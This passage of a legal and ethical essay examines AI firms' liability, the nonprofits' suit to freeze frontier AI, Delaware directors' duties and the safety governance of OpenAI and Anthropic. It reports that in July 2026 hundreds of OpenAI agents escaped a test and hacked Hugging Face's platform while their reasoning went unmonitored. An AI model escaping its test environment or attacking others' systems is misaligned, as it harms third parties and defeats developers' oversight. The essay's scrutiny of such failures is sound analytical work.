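Investors who miss out on $20 billion because a firm waits lose only money, while the families of people killed by a virus are claiming for physical harm. So negligence law seems to fit Woollard's view that people's bodies deserve stronger protection than their wealth. But the judges' reasons are mostly practical. One careless act can cost an enormous number of people money, because each business that loses customers then buys less from others, and it's hard to decide where liability should end. In the steelworks case, Lord Denning added that most people put up with power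 cuts or insure against them.

The rule also protects property. A dented car can support a negligence claim when the loss of someone's life savings can't, even though losing the savings is worse. People who lose money through fraud or a broken contract can still sue for it. Investors are protected by contracts and company law, including the right in some cases to sue directors, so they need negligence law less than a stranger does. The rule therefore gives only modest support to ranking bodily safety above returns.

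### Chatbots as products

Most suits against AI firms so far concern people who had used chatbots. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a Florida mother sued the maker of the Character.AI app after her 14-year-old son, who had talked with its chatbots for months, killed himself. In May 2025 a federal judge allowed most of her claims to go ahead. The judge treated the app as a product, at least for claims about its design rather than the ideas its characters expressed. The company and Google, which she had also sued, agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the design was defective.

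Many more families have sued. Bloomberg Law's *Character.AI, Google Sued Again Over Chatbot Harm to Children* (2025) describes three suits in which families accuse the two companies of psychologically abusing teenagers. Tech Policy Press's *November 2025 Tech Litigation Roundup* (2025) counts seven new suits against OpenAI in California's courts. Tech Justice Law's *Ensuring AI Safety* reports that two parents sued OpenAI in May 2026 over a fatal overdose that they blame on ChatGPT's medical advice.

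If a model is a product, a court can examine its design, the decision to release it and the warnings that came with it. A design is usually defective if a reasonable alternative would have made the product safer. The firm in the release case might say that no safer version existed at the time, and a victim's family would answer that the firm knew how to make one and chose not to wait. Warnings mainly help customers. A notice on the screen may help a teenager's parents, but it does nothing to protect people who have never used the model from a virus.

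States have made broader complaints. In its suit against OpenAI, the Florida Department of Legal Affairs alleges that the company's race for market value harmed users and helped mass shooters. Florida relies on a law against deceptive and unfair business practices, so it doesn't have to prove a duty of care to each victim.

### The suit to stop more capable models

On November 12, 2026, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco Superior Court. The plaintiffs are the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI. They want a judge to act before a catastrophe happens, whereas negligence law normally compensates people already injured.

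The groups rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which allows courts to forbid unlawful or unfair business practices. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the groups call unlawful. Two concern development: letting AI systems improve themselves and building systems at least as capable as people. The other three are deploying systems that pose catastrophic risks, systems that hack other people's computers, and systems that can escape their developers' control. The groups also argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance, which Tuoi Tre News' *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic hit with lawsuit seeking halt to frontier AI development* (2026) explains as harm to public health and enjoyment.

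Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* cites as evidence a July 2026 incident in which hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and hacked into another company's platform. It also quotes the companies' leaders on the chance of disaster.

The groups are asking for two court orders, according to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026). One would bar the companies from developing or deploying anything more capable than their best systems on the day of the suit. The other would bar them from letting AI systems conduct or direct research into more capable ones. Both orders would prohibit conduct, so the groups can make their case without claiming that anyone has a duty to rescue the public.

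A private plaintiff under this law must have lost money or property, and being in danger is not enough. ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reports that the groups, which fear human extinction, say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat from AI. The California Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023.

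Bot Mutiny found no ruling when it reported on the case the next day. A Law360 headline, *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon? Not So Fast*, suggests that lawyers were already skeptical of such suits. In *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*, the commentator Pascal Hetzscholdt (2026) thinks that the groups have good evidence of safety problems but a much weaker case for these orders. He points out that proving a technology is risky doesn't prove that a court may halt it. He also objects that the complaint equates not fully understanding a system with having no control over it, even though we allow aircraft and medicines whose behavior nobody can predict perfectly.

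Companies can also be sued for slowing down. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* reports that AI users in Florida and California have accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google of illegally agreeing to slow their work. The suit makes it riskier for a firm that is afraid to slow down alone to ask its rivals to do the same.

### From legal rules to moral ones

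The law's refusal to require rescues does not show that letting people drown is morally acceptable. If a hundred people on a beach ignore a drowning swimmer, a court would have trouble deciding which of them should pay. Judges may also be reluctant to punish people for minding their own business, even when they despise them for it. A critic such as Rachels, who thinks letting someone die is as bad as killing them, could still support the present rule for these reasons.

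The long history of the rule also gives little independent support to premise 1, because most judges probably share the common feeling that drowning someone is worse than not saving them. If Horowitz is right that this feeling comes from the way we think about gains and losses, the same explanation could apply to Cardozo.

The law is better evidence about whether the distinction works in practice. Philosophers have found counterexamples to every definition of doing harm, but courts have used a rough version of the distinction for more than a century by asking who created the risk and adding exceptions as hard cases came up. Companies still sell cars and medicines under these rules, so a firm can't easily object that a stricter duty not to endanger people is too vague to follow or would stop companies from doing business.

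But a firm can win in court and still have acted wrongly. In *Tindall*, the judges decided only that the police owed no damages. Someone who accepts their decision can still think the officers should have stayed until someone had gritted the road.

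## Company law: how far directors must serve investors when others are at risk

A firm's directors have duties to the company and its stockholders, whatever the firm owes the people it injures. If the directors' duties required them to take every profitable risk, those who held back a dangerous model could expect investors to sue. Delaware law matters most here because OpenAI and Anthropic, like most large American companies, are incorporated in Delaware.

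Directors of Delaware corporations have a duty of care, which requires them to inform themselves before they decide. They also have a duty of loyalty, which requires them to act in good faith for the company and its stockholders rather than for themselves.

### Profit from breaking the law

In April 2010 an explosion at a Massey Energy coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Shareholders accused the directors of letting managers flout safety rules to produce more coal. In *In re Massey Energy* (2011), Judge Leo Strine declined to block the company's sale, but he took the accusation seriously and wrote that "Delaware law does not charter law breakers". Directors who knowingly make a company break the law are disloyal to it, even if they do it to enrich shareholders.

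Directors therefore can't defend breaking the law by showing that the profit exceeds the likely fine. A California law, SB 53, requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and the fine for a violation is at most $1 million. In the release case, investors would gain $20 billion, which is 20,000 times the maximum fine, but a board that knowingly ignored its framework for that gain would still breach its duty of loyalty.

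But a firm largely writes its own framework. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition of advocates that monitors OpenAI, complains that the framework OpenAI published in May 2026 to comply with SB 53 is weaker than its older Preparedness Framework. For example, only the older document commits the company to stop developing a model that reaches a critical level of dangerous capability. The rule in *Massey* doesn't cover promises that a firm can legally break.

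### Dangers the board must watch

Directors can also be disloyal by not paying attention. *In re Caremark* (1996) concerned a healthcare company that had to pay about $250 million after making illegal payments to doctors. Chancellor William Allen wrote that a board must try in good faith to set up a system for learning whether the company is obeying the law. But he made such cases hard for shareholders to win by requiring them to show a sustained or systematic failure of oversight.

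In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), a shareholder sued the directors of Blue Bell Creameries after the company sold ice cream contaminated with listeria and three people died. The board had no committee on food safety and did not regularly discuss it. Most such suits are dismissed, but the Delaware Supreme Court, in an opinion by Chief Justice Strine, let this one proceed because food safety was "mission critical" for a company that made only ice cream. In 2021 another Delaware judge allowed a similar suit against Boeing's directors over two crashes of the 737 Max that killed 346 people.

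A board that never asked whether its models could help a terrorist or escape from a test environment would be in much the same position as Blue Bell's board. But directors who receive regular reports on these dangers, discuss them, and then vote for an early release have probably done what *Marchand* requires. Shareholders would find it even harder to win if the release broke no law. In a 2009 case about Citigroup's losses on subprime mortgages, a Delaware judge refused to hold directors liable for failing to foresee a business risk.

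These suits protect the public only indirectly. The shareholder sues on the company's behalf, and any damages go to the company. Boeing's directors settled for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid to Boeing, and the passengers' families had to bring their own claims.

Most investors own shares in many companies, so an AI disaster could cost them far more than their stake in the firm that caused it. In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* (2024), a Meta shareholder argued that the company's directors had hurt diversified investors by pursuing profits in ways that damaged the rest of the economy. The judge dismissed the suit because directors of a Delaware company owe their duties to stockholders as investors in that company. A shareholder in an AI firm therefore probably couldn't sue its directors for endangering the rest of her portfolio.

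### Giving up profit that the law allows

If no law forbids the early release but the board would rather wait, in practice it almost certainly can. Under the business judgment rule, courts presume that directors who informed themselves and had nothing personal to gain acted honestly for the company, and they leave the decision alone if it had any rational business purpose. The board could say that a disaster would bring lawsuits and tighter regulation, or that customers prefer a careful company, and judges wouldn't check its calculations.

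The harder question is whether directors may delay a release solely to protect strangers. In the release case, the six-month delay costs investors about a thousand times what it saves them on average, and an honest board might admit this. The legal scholar Rogge, in *Humanity Constrains Loyalty*, asks whether a loyal director may ever put strangers first in this way.

The best-known case against letting directors put other people's interests ahead of investors' is *Dodge v. Ford* (1919). Henry Ford cut the price of his cars instead of paying larger dividends, and said he wanted to spread the benefits of industry as widely as possible. The Dodge brothers, who owned shares, sued him, and the Michigan Supreme Court made the company pay a dividend. The court accepted that directors may spend money on incidental good works, such as a hospital for employees, but said they may not run a business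 mainly for the benefit of people other than its shareholders.

Some of the scholars Rogge cites think the case is really about a controlling owner mistreating a minority, since the Dodges also made cars and Ford may have wanted to hurt a competitor. But Delaware's courts have ruled similarly. In *eBay v. Newmark* (2010), a judge struck down a measure that Craigslist's controlling shareholders had adopted to protect its community-minded culture from eBay, a minority shareholder. The judge wrote that a corporation isn't an appropriate vehicle for "purely philanthropic ends" when other stockholders want a return.

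Strine also reads Delaware law this way. In an article that Rogge quotes, he calls "strained" the idea that directors may put other interests of their choosing ahead of stockholders' interests. On this reading, directors must obey the law whatever it costs the company, but when the law leaves them a choice, they may protect outsiders only as a way of serving stockholders.

Rogge argues that human rights limit what the duty of loyalty can require in the first place. His argument doesn't depend on reading a duty to the public into the duty of loyalty. He compares loyalty to a drawing of an urn, whose outline depends on the space around it, and treats human rights as part of that space. On this view, directors don't need company law's permission to respect human rights. Rogge draws on the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen's idea that human rights give rise to law, rather than the other way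 round.

He also thinks that *Dodge* is a poor guide when people's safety is at stake. Ford was deciding how generous to be to his customers, which is different from deciding whether to threaten the lives of people who have nothing to do with the company. This difference is close to the distinction between doing and allowing harm. Neither Ford nor the owners of Craigslist had given up profit to avoid killing anyone.

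Rogge's argument is more convincing as ethics than as a prediction of how courts will rule. He thinks human rights constrain directors whatever company law requires, so a director could agree with him and still lose a lawsuit. Rogge would also need to explain when a very small risk to someone's life violates their rights, which is the problem with premise 3.

The American Law Institute's principles of corporate governance allow a company to take account of ethical considerations appropriate to the responsible conduct of business, even if doing so doesn't increase its profits. The principles don't bind Delaware's courts. Those courts seldom have to decide whether directors may act this way, because well-advised directors rarely admit to sacrificing profit.

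### Why balancing is not ranking

Directors of a public benefit corporation must balance returns against other interests, so they don't need a business reason for waiting. They could openly say they were giving up $20 billion to avoid endangering strangers.

Directors could also release the model. As The Fletcher School's *Does AI serve society or shareholders* points out, the board decides how to weigh the interests it must consider. Directors satisfy the statute if they inform themselves, have no conflict of interest, and don't make a decision that no person of sound judgment would approve. One board might wait because it thinks ten expected deaths are too many, while another might value those deaths at $100 million and release the model on the same evidence. Both would have balanced the interests, but a board that ranked safety above returns couldn't cite returns as its reason for release.

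Only stockholders, not the people in danger, can sue over the balance directors strike. In a listed company, those suing must together hold at least 2 percent of the shares, or $2 million worth if that is less. Enforcing the public's interests is therefore left to investors, who have the least reason to object to a profitable release.

### OpenAI's rule for safety decisions

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and later set up a business under the nonprofit's control. To turn that business into a public benefit corporation, it needed to satisfy the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities. Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of the state's nonprofits, and *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (Delaware Department of Justice, 2025) identifies OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity". In October 2025 both attorneys general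 agreed not to object, on conditions that included a rule for safety decisions.

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) requires the company's charter to make directors consider only the mission in safety and security matters. They "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest". The mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most work better than people, benefits all of humanity.

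If the release case arose at OpenAI, its directors would have to disregard the investors' $20 billion. They wouldn't need to decide whether killing is ten or 200 times harder to justify than letting die, because they wouldn't be weighing investors' gains against the deaths.

The agreement also preserves the powers of the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee. The company must give the committee a contractual right to approve the company's actions on safety and security. The committee can halt a release even when the model's risks fall within the company's own limits. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may attend the company's board meetings but may not be a director of the company.

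On other matters, directors still balance stockholders' interests against other interests. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) criticizes the rule for not explicitly covering lobbying, so directors might weigh stockholders' profits when deciding whether to oppose a safety law. The coalition also notes that stockholders can remove up to a third of the company's directors in any year by a two-thirds vote. The nonprofit will receive extra shares if the company's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years, which gives it its own reason to favor speed.

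Another weakness is that directors might still count revenue as a means to the mission. A director might argue that revenue from an early release would pay for research that benefits humanity. OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone* presents the company's mission and its commercial success as advancing together. If directors could reason this way, the ban on considering stockholders' interests would exclude very little.

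The mission's wording also matters more when directors may consider only the mission. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI dropped the word "safely" from the mission statement in its latest tax filing. The change may have little legal effect, because the agreement refers to the mission in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, and Delaware's announcement describes that mission as including safe development.

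### A charitable mission, not a theory of harm

OpenAI's rule putting safety ahead of returns comes from charity law, which requires the people who run a charity to use its assets for its stated purpose. The rule doesn't rest on the doctrine of doing and allowing harm. The attorneys general could insist on it because OpenAI had started as a charity, and they would have had no such power over an ordinary company that posed the same danger.

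The difference matters when the benefit of a release isn't money. If an early release would save slightly more people than it was expected to kill, directors who consider only what benefits humanity might well approve it, but someone who accepted premises 1 and 3 would tell them to wait.

The mission can also require OpenAI to help others. The agreement makes OpenAI publish its Charter, in which it promises that if a safety-conscious project comes close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start assisting it. A duty not to harm people wouldn't normally require a firm to help a rival.

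### Whether OpenAI has followed the rule

In May 2026 Kolter testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Not For Private Gain reports that he said the safety committee had formally requested a delay twice and had held up other models by asking for more information before its final review. He said nobody had resisted. The testimony shows that the committee can slow a release, but OpenAI hasn't disclosed why the committee asked for the delays, so they may have cost investors very little.

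In September 2026 the coalition rated OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with the rule that directors consider only the mission. Its main evidence is the July attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On June 27, OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to one of its tests but advised that stopping the test "was not required". After the agents crashed a server on July 4, OpenAI patched it and resumed testing three days later. OpenAI also admitted that it had not monitored the models' reasoning in these tests.

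The coalition doesn't know whether anyone told the safety committee about the earlier warnings. The committee's members are part-time directors, and the coalition found no public evidence that they have their own staff to help them oversee the company.

All this is good evidence of poor oversight but weaker evidence that directors broke the rule. The rule concerns what directors consider, and OpenAI's staff could have kept the tests running out of overconfidence, without considering stockholders. Outsiders will seldom know the reason unless a lawsuit reveals emails or minutes. Compliance with a rule that required particular precautions would be easier to check.

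The directors' reasons are even harder to judge because most of them sit on both boards. The agreement required one director besides Kolter to sit only on the nonprofit's board, and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano took that role in September 2026. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. *OpenAI Report Card*, which is highly critical of the company, accepts that his appointment met the requirement but objects that the nonprofit's other nine directors still sit on both boards. Those nine must ignore stockholders' returns when discussing a model's safety but consider them when discussing its price.

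In November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack (ABC News, *California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate safeguards*, 2026). The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed advanced models without adequate safeguards, and cites the state's unfair competition and nuisance laws. To win under those laws, the state probably won't have to prove that any director was thinking about stockholders' money.

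### Anthropic's trust and founders

Anthropic protects its public benefit mainly through the choice of its directors. According to its October 2026 filing, the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board, and the trustees may not directly own the company's stock. The seven founders have 50.1 percent of the vote on almost everything else, through a single share that their holding company owns. They keep that vote even if they give away 80 percent of their stock, as each has pledged to do. They lose it once the number of founders in the holding company has been below three for 90 days.

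Investors who were angry about a delay would therefore struggle to replace the board, whereas OpenAI's stockholders can vote out some of its directors. But the arrangement would also protect Anthropic's directors from investors who thought they had released a model too early. The directors still have to balance returns against the public benefit, so in the release case they could consider the $20 billion and decide how much weight to give it.

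The trustees could choose directors who would put safety first. Anthropic would then behave much as if its duty to the public ranked above its duty to investors, but only because of those directors' convictions, and later trustees could choose directors who disagreed. The trust's power to elect directors has no end date, though it could be amended.
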